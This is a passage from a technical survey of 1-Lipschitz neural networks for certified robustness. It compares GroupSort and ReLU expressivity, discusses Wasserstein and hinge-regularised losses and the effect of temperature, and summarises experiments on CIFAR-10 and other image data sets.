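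The absolute value function is usually built from ReLUs as $|x| = \max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$. The first layer has weights $(1,-1)$ and the last layer $(1,1)$, each with norm $\sqrt{2}$. Dividing both by $\sqrt{2}$ meets the constraint that each norm be at most 1, but the network then computes $|x|/2$. With one hidden layer, no choice of weights gives a steeper symmetric V, because the weights of the units that switch on to the right of zero and of those that switch on to the left count towards the same norm limit of 1.

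The loss of slope makes the certificates smaller. Suppose the task is to separate the points with $|x| < 1$ from those with $|x| > 1$. The ideal score is $|x| - 1$. The constrained ReLU network can compute $(|x|-1)/2$, which has the same decision boundary but halves every certified radius. More generally, the score with the best certificates is the signed distance to the boundary. It has slope 1 almost everywhere, so these ReLU networks cannot represent it unless the boundary is flat.

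#### Sorting instead of ReLU

Anil and colleagues replace ReLU with an activation they call GroupSort, which divides the values in a layer into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, which they call MaxMin, it turns a pair $(a,b)$ into its larger and smaller member. Sorting only changes the order of the values, so it preserves the length of the gradient, but it is still nonlinear because the order depends on the input. Three steps, all with norm 1, now give the absolute value exactly:

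$$x \;\mapsto\; \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(x,\,-x) \;\mapsto\; \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(|x|,\,-|x|) \;\mapsto\; |x|.$$

The middle step is the sort, and the last takes the inner product with $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$.

To test how much this matters, they trained networks to estimate Wasserstein distances. $W_1$ is the largest difference between a 1-Lipschitz function's average values on two distributions, so a network that cannot represent the best function underestimates the distance. They chose pairs of distributions with a true distance of exactly 1, for which the best function is a cone with slope 1. The estimates were as follows, where FullSort means sorting the whole layer at once.

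| Activation | 128 inputs, depth 3 | 128 inputs, depth 7 | 512 inputs, depth 3 | 512 inputs, depth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| FullSort | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

ReLU networks recovered little more than half of the distance, and extra depth helped only slightly. MaxMin and FullSort are equally expressive in principle, since either can reproduce the other with enough layers. The gap between them in the table therefore comes from depth and training, so not every shortfall of a Lipschitz network is a limit on what it can represent.

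Orthogonal weight matrices matter as much as the activation. Anil and colleagues estimated the distance between real handwritten digits and digits from an image generator. A higher estimate is closer to the true distance. ReLU networks with only a bound on the spectral norm reached 0.95. Changing only the activation to MaxMin gave 1.36, making only the matrices orthogonal gave 1.40, and making both changes gave 2.16. A bound on the spectral norm controls only the largest singular value, so the matrix may still shrink the gradient in other directions.

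Classification rarely needs slope 1 everywhere, but the same conflict appears. In a test on handwritten digits, the networks were allowed a Lipschitz constant of 10. The ReLU network reached only about 8, while the GroupSort network came much closer to 10. Under tighter limits, more of the ReLU network's units stayed active, and in the worst case about 10% of them were active for every input and so added no nonlinearity.

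#### Universal approximation

One function that ReLU misses and GroupSort captures doesn't prove that GroupSort captures all of them. Anil and colleagues prove this with a version of the Stone-Weierstrass theorem, a classical result on approximation. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be a set of scalar 1-Lipschitz functions on a closed and bounded region, with two properties:

1. If $f$ and $g$ belong to $\mathcal{A}$, so do $\max(f,g)$ and $\min(f,g)$. A set with this property is called a lattice.
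2. For any two points $x$ and $y$, and any two values $a$ and $b$ that differ by no more than the distance between the points, some function in $\mathcal{A}$ takes the value $a$ at $x$ and $b$ at $y$.

Then $\mathcal{A}$ contains functions as close as we like to any scalar 1-Lipschitz function on that region.

To see why, let $f$ be the target and $\eta$ the error we accept. For any two points $x$ and $y$, some function in $\mathcal{A}$ equals $f$ at both, and it lies below $f + \eta$ near $y$. If we keep $x$ fixed and vary $y$, finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover the region, because it is closed and bounded. The minimum of the corresponding functions lies below $f + \eta$ everywhere and still equals $f$ at $x$, so it lies above $f - \eta$ near $x$. As $x$ varies, finitely many of these new neighbourhoods also cover the region, and the maximum of the corresponding minima is within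 $\eta$ of $f$ everywhere.

GroupSort networks have both properties. A single linear layer can produce any two values that the Lipschitz constraint allows at two given inputs. A GroupSort network can also compute the maximum of two others by running them side by side, sorting their two outputs and keeping the larger one.

Running two networks side by side, as the proof does, can break the spectral-norm constraint used in practice. Both networks read the same input, so their first weight matrices stack into one taller matrix, which can have spectral norm $\sqrt{2}$ even if each original matrix has norm 1. Anil and colleagues therefore prove the theorem for a different constraint, under which the absolute values in each row of a later weight matrix add up to at most 1. Networks with orthogonal matrices work better in practice, but Anil and colleagues had no proof that these networks could approximate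 every 1-Lipschitz function. Béthune and colleagues still described this result as missing, although neither group had found a function that such networks failed to approximate.

ReLU itself turns out to be usable if the architecture changes. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, study residual blocks of the form

$$x \;\mapsto\; x - \tau W^\top \sigma(Wx+b),$$

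where $\sigma$ is ReLU, $W$ has spectral norm at most 1 and $\tau$ lies between 0 and 2. The CPL layer from the previous section has the same form. Take two inputs, $W = (-1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, $b = 0$ and $\tau = 2$. If the second input is the smaller, the ReLU is off and the block changes nothing. If it is the larger, the block swaps the two, so that $(3,5)$ becomes $(5,3)$. This is exactly MaxMin. Anil and colleagues' negative result doesn't apply, because the connection around the ReLU carries the gradient even when the unit is off.

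Murari and colleagues prove two approximation theorems for such networks. In one, width and depth can both grow without limit, but the first linear map has no norm constraint of its own, so anyone training the network has to keep the overall Lipschitz constant at 1 by some other means. The theorem doesn't cover existing implementations, which do constrain the first map.

In the other theorem, constrained linear maps sit between the blocks, and a width of $d + 3$ is enough for $d$ inputs, or 3,075 for a CIFAR-10 image. The construction uses the fact that any continuous piecewise-linear function is a maximum of minima of linear functions. The network carries a copy of the input through every layer, computes one linear piece at a time and keeps a running minimum and maximum in the three extra coordinates. Each piece adds depth, and the theorem doesn't bound how many pieces a real classifier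 would need.

#### From one output to several

These theorems concern networks with a single output, because the lattice argument depends on maxima and minima. For vector-valued functions, taking the maximum in each component can break the Lipschitz condition. For example, the functions $(t,0)$ and $(0,t)$ are both 1-Lipschitz for positive $t$, but their componentwise maximum $(t,t)$ has Lipschitz constant $\sqrt{2}$. Anil and colleagues extend their theorem to vector-valued functions only for distances in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Murari and colleagues can approximate any 1-Lipschitz vector-valued function in the $\ell_2$ norm, but they cannot guarantee that the approximating network is 1-Lipschitz.

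One way around this is to run a separate scalar network for each class. *Deep backward multistep high-order regression methods* (2026), a paper on solving differential equations with neural networks, does this with GroupSort networks and states that with $k$ outputs, the overall Lipschitz constant can be as large as $\sqrt{k}$ times that of each output, or about 3.16 times for ten classes.

Limiting the theorems to scalar outputs reduces a classifier's certified radius by at most about 30% and doesn't reduce its accuracy. A prediction depends only on the difference between two scores, and the difference between two 1-Lipschitz scores has Lipschitz constant at most 2, however many classes there are. The certified radius is then the margin divided by 2 instead of by $\sqrt{2}$.

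### Data that allow a Lipschitz solution

Even with ideal layers, the data might rule out a classifier that is both accurate and robust. If a cat image and a dog image were only 0.1 apart, no classifier could classify both correctly and keep each prediction unchanged within a radius of 0.1. But Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) proved in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that if any two points from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, some classifier is correct on all the data and robust within radius $r$.

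For two classes $A$ and $B$, a short formula gives such a classifier:

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(d(x,B) - d(x,A)\big),$$

where $d(x,A)$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest point of $A$. A distance to a set is 1-Lipschitz, so half the difference between two of them is 1-Lipschitz too. At a point of $A$, the second distance is zero and the first is at least $2r$, so $f$ is at least $r$. At a point of $B$ it is at most $-r$. Every data point then has the right sign and a certified radius of at least $r$.

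Béthune and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that the classes of CIFAR-10 and MNIST are separate in practice. That evidence comes from a finite set of images, and the gap between classes could shrink as more images are added. The formula also requires the complete classes. With only training examples, its sign gives the class of the nearest training image, which may be the wrong class for a new image. Separation removes one possible obstacle, but it doesn't show that the classifier can be learned.

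Gai and colleagues start from the opposite premise, that on continuous data the target function cannot be Lipschitz at the boundary between two classes. This is true of the label but not necessarily of the score, and a robustness certificate requires only that the score be Lipschitz.

Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over the interval from $-1$ to 1, and the label is the sign of $x$. The label jumps at zero, where the classes meet, but the score $f(x) = x$ is 1-Lipschitz and gives the right class everywhere except at zero. For perturbations of up to 0.1, its certified accuracy is 90%, because the tenth of the inputs that lie within 0.1 of zero cannot be certified. An attacker can move each of those inputs across the boundary, so the loss of accuracy comes from the problem and not from the Lipschitz constraint. If the classes have a gap of $2r$ between them, even the label is Lipschitz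 on the data, with constant $1/r$, because it changes by 2 over a distance of at least $2r$.

The premise therefore gives no reason to abandon Lipschitz scores. Gai and colleagues also acknowledge in the same paper that GroupSort networks can approximate any Lipschitz function. Their remaining argument is that such networks are difficult to train.

### The number of parameters and training examples

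An approximation theorem permits a network of any size, and the existence of a good classifier doesn't tell us how many examples it takes to find it. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) address the size of the network in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. Suppose there are $n$ training examples with $d$ input values each, some of the variation in the labels is noise, and the model has $p$ parameters of reasonable size. If the model fits the training labels more closely than the noise level allows for, then, up to constants and logarithms,

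$$L \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

Their law requires the inputs to satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that a Lipschitz function of a random input is rarely far from its average. For example, if the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in a high dimension $d$, a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ typically varies by only about $L/\sqrt{d}$.

A rough calculation shows where the inequality comes from. Suppose the labels $y_i$ are random signs, $+1$ or $-1$, and $f$ is a fixed function. For $f$ to fit them, the sum of $y_i f(x_i)$ over the training points must be about $n$. Because the labels are independent of $f$, the variation in $f$ typically contributes only about $L\sqrt{n/d}$ to this sum, and the average of $f$ contributes little because the labels nearly cancel. The required sum is $\sqrt{nd}/L$ times larger than the typical one, and the probability of such a large deviation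 is about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent, very roughly, $e^p$ different functions, so one of them can be expected to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, which is the same inequality rearranged.

For a data set the size of CIFAR-10, $n$ is 50,000 and $d$ is 3,072. A model with 50,000 parameters, one for each example, would need a Lipschitz constant of about 55 to fit noisy labels. Reducing the constant to about 1 would take around 154 million parameters. These figures leave out unknown constants, and photographs may vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways, so the figures illustrate how the requirement grows but can't determine how large a particular network should be.

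The law limits the certified radius of a small 1-Lipschitz network, but doesn't prevent the network from classifying all its training data correctly. Suppose the network gives every training point the right sign with a score of at least $m$ in size, so that $m$ is a certified radius for every training point. Multiplying the scores by $1/m$ and cutting them off at $+1$ and $-1$ gives a function that fits the labels exactly and has Lipschitz constant at most $1/m$. By the law, $1/m$ is then at least about $\sqrt{nd/p}$, so $m$ is at most about $\sqrt{p/(nd)}$. The limit on the certified radius applies to every network that fits noisy labels, whether or not it was constrained during training.

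#### Fitting random labels

Béthune and colleagues tested the capacity of a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes. They replaced all the labels with random ones, so the network could only memorise them. The network had two orthogonal layers of 1,024 units with GroupSort and a final layer with bounded norm, and it reached 99.96% accuracy on the training images. Accuracy on new images was 1%, the rate of random guessing.

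With a loss that rewards large margins, the network also reached 99.8% training accuracy on the random labels, and 91% of the training images were classified correctly with a certificate at radius 36/255. At 72/255, the share was 19%. With the more usual cross-entropy loss, certified accuracy at 36/255 was only 38%. Béthune and colleagues explain that a training image can have a certified radius of up to half its distance to the nearest image with another label, even if the labels are meaningless. They used power iteration to estimate the network's Lipschitz constant at 1.002, so the certificates depend on that estimate having converged.

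This is strong evidence that a network with a Lipschitz constraint can still fit complicated data. It is also compatible with the law of robustness. The network had about 4.3 million weights, for which the formula permits a margin of roughly a sixth of the typical input length. The radius of 0.14 is far smaller, at only half a percent of the length (about 28) of an image whose pixel values are all 0.5.

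The result also shows how little certified accuracy on the training set reveals. On new images the same network's certified accuracy was zero.

#### How many examples a guarantee needs

Béthune and colleagues prove that 1-Lipschitz classifiers with a fixed margin $m$ can learn from finitely many examples, however large the network. They bound the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way. Two points with opposite labels and scores of magnitude at least $m$ must lie at least $2m$ apart, and a bounded space can hold only finitely many points that far apart.

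In high dimensions, however, that number is enormous. For images of 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1 and a margin of 36/255, their lower bound on the VC dimension has more than 5,000 digits. A training set of 50,000 images is far too small for the guarantee to be informative. They also prove that the training loss approaches the loss on new data as the number of examples grows, but they don't show how quickly. Whether a Lipschitz network does well on new images therefore has to be tested experimentally.

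### Which of the claims hold

Of the four claims, only the one about size and samples still holds in general. Large certified radii on noisy data require many parameters, and no useful theorem guarantees that 50,000 images are enough to train a network to achieve them. But this applies to any robust classifier, including one trained with a transport penalty, so it is no reason to prefer OTAD.

The claim about layers holds for plain ReLU networks with a norm constraint on every matrix, the networks Huster and colleagues examined. GroupSort and suitable residual blocks remove the limit for scalar functions, although the proof doesn't cover the orthogonal networks that people prefer to train. The claims about decision boundaries and the data are wrong for classification. A 1-Lipschitz score can have any boundary, and it can be accurate without a gap between the classes, though it needs one to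 be robust at every data point.

When a Lipschitz network scores poorly on CIFAR-10, then, it is unlikely to be because the network cannot represent a good classifier. Training is a more likely cause, and the loss is the first part of it to examine because it sets the trade-off between accuracy and margin.

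## The Wasserstein distance as a training loss, and the choice between accuracy and certified radius

Training minimises a loss, and the function with the lowest loss may not be the most accurate one the network can represent. The choice of loss matters more than usual for 1-Lipschitz networks. Some losses produce high accuracy, while others produce large certified radii but more errors. The loss based on the Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is the extreme case of the second kind.

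### Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality

Suppose that inputs with label $+1$ have the distribution $P$ and inputs with label $-1$ have the distribution $Q$. By the Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality theorem,

$$W_1(P,Q) = \max_{f \text{ 1-Lipschitz}} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P} f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q} f(z) \Big).$$

The minimum transport cost between the two classes therefore equals the largest difference in mean score that a 1-Lipschitz function can have between them.

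One half of the theorem takes a single line. Let $\pi$ be any plan for moving $P$ onto $Q$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_P f - \mathbb{E}_Q f = \int \big(f(x)-f(z)\big)\,d\pi(x,z) \;\le\; \int \|x-z\|\,d\pi(x,z),$$

so no 1-Lipschitz function can produce a difference larger than the cost of any plan. The harder half is that the best function and the cheapest plan give the same number. Take the earlier example of moving points at 0 and 1 to 2 and 3, where $W_1$ is 2. The function $f(x) = x$ has a mean of 2.5 on the second pair and 0.5 on the first, a difference of exactly 2.

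Equality also determines much of the best function's shape, because the score must change by the full length of every route that the optimal transport plan uses. Wasserstein GANs, a family of image generators, train such a function to tell real images from generated ones, and it seems natural to use one as a classifier.

### The largest mean radius and its errors

With two classes, the sign of $f(x)$ gives the prediction and $|f(x)|$ is a certified radius. Béthune and colleagues measure robustness by the mean of $y f(x)$, where $y$ is the correct label, so the radius counts as positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. If the classes are equally common, this measure is half the difference between the mean of $f(x)$ on the positive class and its mean on the negative class. By duality, the function that attains $W_1$ therefore has the highest mean signed radius of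 all 1-Lipschitz functions.

It can still be a bad classifier. Put positive points at 0, 4 and 8 and negative points at 3, 7 and 11. The cheapest plan moves each positive point 3 to the right, so $W_1 = 3$, and every maximiser must fall by 3 from 0 to 3, from 4 to 7 and from 8 to 11. In the gaps from 3 to 4 and from 7 to 8 it can rise by at most 1. Hence

$$f(8) \;\le\; f(7)+1 \;=\; f(4)-2 \;\le\; f(3)-1.$$

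The positive point at 8 always scores lower than the negative point at 3. Adding a constant to $f$ moves the threshold without changing the difference in means, but no threshold classifies both points correctly. The table gives the scores of one maximiser with the best possible threshold, and of two other 1-Lipschitz functions. Positive points should have positive scores.

| Function | 0 (+) | 3 (−) | 4 (+) | 7 (−) | 8 (+) | 11 (−) | Mean of $yf(x)$ |
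|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $W_1$ maximiser | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 | −1.5 | −4.5 | 1.50 |
| Hinge-regularised ($m = 0.5$, $\alpha > 1$) | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 | 1.17 |
| Signed distance function | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.83 |

The $W_1$ maximiser misclassifies the point at 8, with a certified radius of 1.5. The signed distance function, with its boundaries halfway between neighbouring points, makes no errors but has a much smaller mean radius. Which is more robust depends on the budget. At a radius of 0.5, the signed distance function has a certified accuracy of 100% and the $W_1$ maximiser 83%. At a radius of 2, the figures are 0% and 50%.

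The maximiser does worse on longer rows of points. With $n$ pairs in the same pattern, no threshold classifies more than $n+2$ of the $2n$ points correctly, so the error approaches one half as $n$ grows, even though the classes never overlap. Béthune and colleagues prove this limit with the same construction. They give the highest possible accuracy for 20 pairs as 52.5%, but they leave out one correctly classified point, and the right figure is 55%.

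The problem also arises outside contrived rows of points. In *Achieving Robustness in Classification Using Optimal Transport with Hinge Regularization*, Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2021) trained a network to maximise the difference between the classes' mean scores on "two moons", a standard toy data set of two interlocking crescents. The crescents are easy to separate, yet the scores of the two classes overlapped and accuracy was poor. This objective rewards raising the score of a point that is already safe as much as correcting an error.

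### Adding a hinge

Serrurier and colleagues keep the transport term and add a penalty for errors and small margins. For labels $+1$ and $-1$, the loss on one example is

$$-\,y f(x) \;+\; \alpha \max\big(0,\; m - y f(x)\big).$$

The first term is the transport objective, which pushes the two classes' scores apart without limit. The second is the hinge loss, which is zero for a correctly classified point whose score has size at least $m$ and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall, $m - yf(x)$. When $yf(x)$ rises by one unit, the total loss falls by 1 beyond the margin $m$ and by $1+\alpha$ inside it. With $\alpha = 50$, the gradient with respect to the score is therefore 51 times as large for an example that is misclassified or inside the margin as for one beyond it. A hinge loss alone would have zero gradient for examples beyond the margin, so it would not push their certified radii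 past $m$.

#### Why it is still a transport problem

The hinge can be rewritten as a choice of weight:

$$\alpha \max\big(0,\; m-yf(x)\big) = \max_{0\le w\le \alpha} w\,\big(m-yf(x)\big).$$

The loss on an example then becomes $-(1+w)\,yf(x) + wm$, where $w$ is the value between 0 and $\alpha$ that maximises the loss. If we hold the weights fixed, finding the best $f$ is the Kantorovich-Rubinstein problem with each point counted $1+w$ times. The full problem is therefore the dual of a transport problem in which the weight of each point may grow by a factor of up to $1+\alpha$, and $m$ is subtracted from the transport cost for each unit of added weight. Serrurier and colleagues prove that this duality holds for general distributions, with the usual constraints on the plan relaxed in this way. They also point out that, in practice, the plan can give more weight to the closest pairs of points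 from opposite classes, which are the hardest to classify.

In the example, suppose each of the six points has a weight of 1 and $m = 0.5$. The original transport cost is 9. Doubling the weight of the points at 3 and 8 reduces it to 8, because the point at 4 can now send its weight to 3, and the point at 8 can send half of its weight to 7. Subtracting $m$ for each of the two added units leaves 7. The extra weight falls on the two points that a $W_1$ maximiser can't both classify correctly.

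#### What the two parameters control

Summed over the six points, the loss is $-9 + 2\alpha$ for the $W_1$ maximiser and $-7$ for the hinge-regularised function in the table. The hinge-regularised function, which makes no errors, therefore has the lower loss only when $\alpha > 1$. The parameter $\alpha$ thus sets how much the mean radius can fall to correct an error without raising the loss.

The margin $m$ determines which points count as too close to the boundary. The points at 3 and 4 are 1 apart, so 0.5 is the largest margin that all six points can reach. A margin of 5 would put every point inside the hinge's sloping part. Both terms would then be proportional to $yf(x)$, up to a constant, so minimising the loss would give the $W_1$ maximiser again, however large $\alpha$ was. Serrurier and colleagues describe the same effect as a weakness of pure hinge losses with a large margin.

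They also state that if the classes are more than $2m$ apart, any minimiser of the loss classifies perfectly and has zero hinge loss. Their proposition allows even $\alpha = 0$, but the claim can't be right for every $\alpha$. For any $m$ below 0.5, the six points satisfy the condition, but the minimiser makes an error unless $\alpha$ is at least 1. The result is best read as applying when $\alpha$ is large enough.

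#### More than two classes

For $q$ classes, Serrurier and colleagues train $q$ scores, each separating one class from the others. They apply the two-class loss to each score and add up the results. They normalise each output of the last layer separately, so every score is 1-Lipschitz by itself, and the certified radius is half the difference between the two highest scores.

Béthune and colleagues replace $yf(x)$ with the margin of the correct class (its score minus the highest other score). With two classes, this reduces to the original loss on $f_1 - f_2$. In their experiments, it gave higher robust accuracy and trained faster than the one-against-all version.

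### The experiments of 2021

Serrurier and colleagues compared the new loss with four alternatives on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the task of detecting eyeglasses in photographs of celebrities. The five networks for each task shared a basic architecture. Three used orthogonalised layers and sorting activations, and differed only in the loss. The fourth was an ordinary network with adversarial training. The fifth combined orthogonalised layers with ReLU and cross-entropy, and did not converge on the eyeglasses task. That task had 16,914 training images and the same number of test images, each 128 by 128 pixels, and 38% of the people wore glasses. The new loss used $\alpha = 50$ and $m = 1$.

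The table gives accuracies in per cent for the eyeglasses task, with and without attacks in the $\ell_2$ norm. FGSM takes a single gradient step, and the Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that alters the network's prediction.

| Attack and budget | Adversarial training | Hinge only | Cross-entropy | Transport with hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.0 | 97.2 | 94.5 | 96.1 |
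| FGSM, 2 | 90.5 | 86.8 | 81.4 | 87.4 |
| PGD, 2 | 82.0 | 88.7 | 84.2 | 88.8 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 2 | 32.1 | 80.8 | 79.0 | 88.6 |
| FGSM, 5 | 83.0 | 37.7 | 43.9 | 64.0 |
| PGD, 5 | 61.4 | 34.9 | 48.0 | 69.8 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 5 | 13.2 | 29.5 | 32.8 | 56.4 |

The worst result in each column is the one that counts. At a budget of 2, the transport loss has a clear advantage over the other losses for 1-Lipschitz networks. It keeps 87.4% accuracy, against 80.8% for the hinge alone and 32.1% for adversarial training, though its ordinary accuracy is about two points lower than that of adversarial training. At a budget of 5 the advantage means less, because the transport loss keeps only 56.4%, while a classifier that always answers "no glasses" would be right on about 62% of the images under any attack.

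The attacks also look weaker than they should be. PGD takes many steps where FGSM takes one, so a well-tuned PGD should do at least as much damage, but in several rows it does less. At a budget of 5, for instance, the network trained with the transport loss keeps 69.8% accuracy under PGD and 64.0% under FGSM. A stronger attack might lower the accuracies in every column. Certificates don't establish the networks' true robustness either, because Serrurier and colleagues normalised their convolutional layers by an average factor, which they acknowledge is not a strict bound on the Lipschitz constant.

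The changes that fooled the adversarially trained network were barely visible, while those that fooled the network with the transport loss had a clear structure. The attack added something like glasses around the eyes of people without them, and tended to erase the glasses of people who wore them. A possible explanation from the theory is that, where the best function has a gradient of length 1, the gradient points along the transport route towards the other class, and the nearest adversarial example seems to lie in the same direction. *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* proves a version of this and argues that such a change should count as an explanation of the prediction (what would have to be different for the answer to change) instead of as an attack.

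### Temperature in the cross-entropy loss

Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, which has no explicit margin. For two classes it is

$$\log\!\big(1+e^{-\tau\, y f(x)}\big),$$

where the temperature factor $\tau$ multiplies the score. Common software sets $\tau = 1$. An ordinary network can ignore this setting, because it can enlarge its scores by increasing its weights. Béthune and colleagues prove that driving the loss to zero makes the Lipschitz constant of an unconstrained network grow without bound. In a test on MNIST, the largest spectral norm among the layers grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data, while accuracy stayed at about 99%.

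A 1-Lipschitz network cannot do this. Suppose the negative class sits at $-0.5$, the positive class at $+0.5$, and $f(x) = x$. This function classifies both points correctly, and no 1-Lipschitz function can separate their scores further. Yet its loss at $\tau = 1$ is $\log(1+e^{-0.5}) = 0.474$, not far below the 0.693 of a function that is zero everywhere. At $\tau = 10$ the loss of the same function is 0.007. Someone judging by the loss at $\tau = 1$ alone would wrongly conclude that the network cannot fit the two points.

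On real data the factor also changes which function training prefers. An example's pull on the weights is proportional to $1/(1+e^{\tau y f(x)})$. Compare a wrongly classified point with $yf(x) = -0.5$ and a correct one with $yf(x) = 0.5$. At $\tau = 1$ the wrong point pulls 1.6 times as hard as the correct one, and at $\tau = 10$ it pulls 148 times as hard. A small factor therefore makes training treat errors and safe points almost alike, which is exactly how the $W_1$ loss treats them. For small $\tau$ the loss is approximately

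$$\log 2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\tau\, y f(x),$$

so in the limit its minimiser is a $W_1$ maximiser. The six points from earlier behave as this predicts. At $\tau = 1$ the error-free hinge-regularised function has a mean loss of 0.34 and the $W_1$ maximiser 0.47, but at $\tau = 0.1$ the order reverses, with 0.638 for the error-free function and 0.626 for the other.

Béthune and colleagues conclude that the default temperature, $\tau = 1$, is partly to blame for the poor accuracy of 1-Lipschitz networks in earlier work. By adjusting the temperature, or the margin of a hinge loss, they trained a small 1-Lipschitz convolutional network to 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10, which was competitive for its time. The network had about 400,000 parameters and no residual connections, batch normalisation or dropout. This result is good evidence that the constraint alone did not cause the earlier low accuracies,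 but it does not measure how many of the predictions come with a useful certificate.

### The curve between the two ends

In theory, the trade-off runs from the signed distance function of the best possible decision boundary, at the accurate end, to the $W_1$ maximiser at the other. The signed distance function gives exact certificates, as explained earlier, but nobody can construct it directly because the best boundary is unknown. The parameters $\tau$, $m$ and $\alpha$ move a network along the curve between the two functions.

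Béthune and colleagues measured one such curve on CIFAR-10 with a network of 1.6 million parameters and no data augmentation, which keeps all the accuracies low. The figures are in per cent.

| $\tau$ | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62.8 | 30.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 62.1 | 42.9 | 25.5 | 13.1 |
| 2 | 56.8 | 44.6 | 33.0 | 23.1 |
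| 1 | 51.0 | 43.3 | 36.2 | 29.3 |
| 0.5 | 45.0 | 39.8 | 34.8 | 30.4 |
| 0.25 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 33.5 | 29.7 |

The best $\tau$ depends on the radius. Certified accuracy is highest at $\tau = 2$ for a radius of 36/255, at 1 for 72/255 and at 0.5 for 108/255. Lowering $\tau$ from 8 to 4 reduces accuracy by less than one point but raises certified accuracy at the smallest radius by twelve points. Lowering it below 0.5 reduces both accuracy and certified accuracy at all three radii, so a lower $\tau$ does not always trade accuracy for robustness.

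The temperature also affects how tight the certificates are. At $\tau = 8$, the network classified 52.5% of the test images correctly under a PGD attack at 36/255, but it could certify only 30.8%. At $\tau = 0.25$ the two figures were 39.5% and 37.0%.

Training on less data reduces the benefit of a high temperature factor. With all 50,000 training images, $\tau = 8$ gave 22 points more accuracy than $\tau = 0.25$. With 1,000 images the difference was 4 points, and $\tau = 8$ had the lower certified accuracy at all three radii.

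A network's position on the curve seems to depend on the final value of $\tau$, not on how $\tau$ changed during training. On Fashion-MNIST, a data set of small clothing images, Béthune and colleagues trained one network with $\tau$ rising from 1 to 2 and another with $\tau$ falling from 4 to 2. The two reached almost the same accuracy, about 77%, and made the same prediction on 93.5% of the validation images. Widening the network moved the whole curve towards higher accuracy and larger radii. Comparing two methods at one setting each can therefore mislead, because the difference may come from $\tau$ alone. Béthune and colleagues recommend comparing whole curves.

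### Offsets, logit annealing and LiST

Later losses combine the temperature with an explicit margin. They subtract an offset $\xi$ from the score of the correct class before computing the cross-entropy, so the loss stays high until the correct class wins by clearly more than $\xi$. With two classes and a margin $M$, the loss is

$$\log\!\big(1+e^{(\xi-M)/\tau}\big).$$

Here $\tau$ divides the scores, as is usual in this later work, so a small $\tau$ acts like a large factor above. For $\tau = 1$ and a margin of 2, the loss without an offset is 0.13 and the example hardly affects training any more, whereas with $\xi = 3$ the loss is 1.31 and the example still affects training strongly. Multiplying the loss by $\tau$ and letting $\tau$ go to zero gives $\max(0, \xi - M)$, which is the hinge loss again. The offset $\xi$ therefore plays the role of $m$, and $\tau$ determines how sharply an example's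 influence fades once its margin exceeds $\xi$.

Logit annealing, which Lai, Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025 together with a new orthogonal layer, belongs to this family. It adds a factor that further reduces an example's influence on training as the network becomes confident about it, so that the network's limited capacity is used to enlarge the margins of the remaining examples.

Dividing the scores by the temperature $\tau$ is equivalent to multiplying the network's allowed Lipschitz constant $L$ by $1/\tau$, so Chiron and colleagues fix the temperature at 1 and vary $L$. Their method, Lipschitz scaling training (*LiST*), chooses $L$ to calibrate the classifier, so that, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. After each pass through the training data, LiST finds the divisor $T$ for the scores that would give the best-fitting confidences on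 held-out images, then replaces $L$ with $L/T$. This lowers the constant if the network is overconfident ($T$ above 1) and raises it if the network is underconfident. On CIFAR-10, starting values from 0.01 to 10 led to final constants within 3% of each other.

The table compares LiST with networks trained at fixed constants, all based on ResNet-18 and tested on CIFAR-10. The calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy. All figures are in per cent.

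| Network | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | AutoAttack at 0.5 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L = 1$ | 63.1 | 55.9 | 47.5 | 23.0 |
| $L = 4$ | 78.2 | 62.1 | 51.8 | 13.5 |
| $L = 16$ | 85.5 | 47.2 | 46.1 | 3.2 |
| $L = 32$ | 86.7 | 30.8 | 41.9 | 1.6 |
| $L = 128$ | 88.6 | 0.8 | 32.8 | 5.5 |
| LiST, $\xi = 0$ | 86.6 | 34.5 | 43.3 | 0.8 |
| LiST, $\xi = 3$ | 76.9 | 63.1 | 53.0 | 1.2 |

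The network with $L = 1$ is worse than the one with $L = 4$ in every column, which again shows how much the default setting hurts performance. $L = 128$ gives the highest accuracy but almost no certificates. Certificates must be so rare partly because they are loose, since 32.8% of the images were still classified correctly under AutoAttack at a budget more than three times the certified radius. In practice, then, networks at the accurate end of the curve are far from the signed distance function, whose certificates would be exact.

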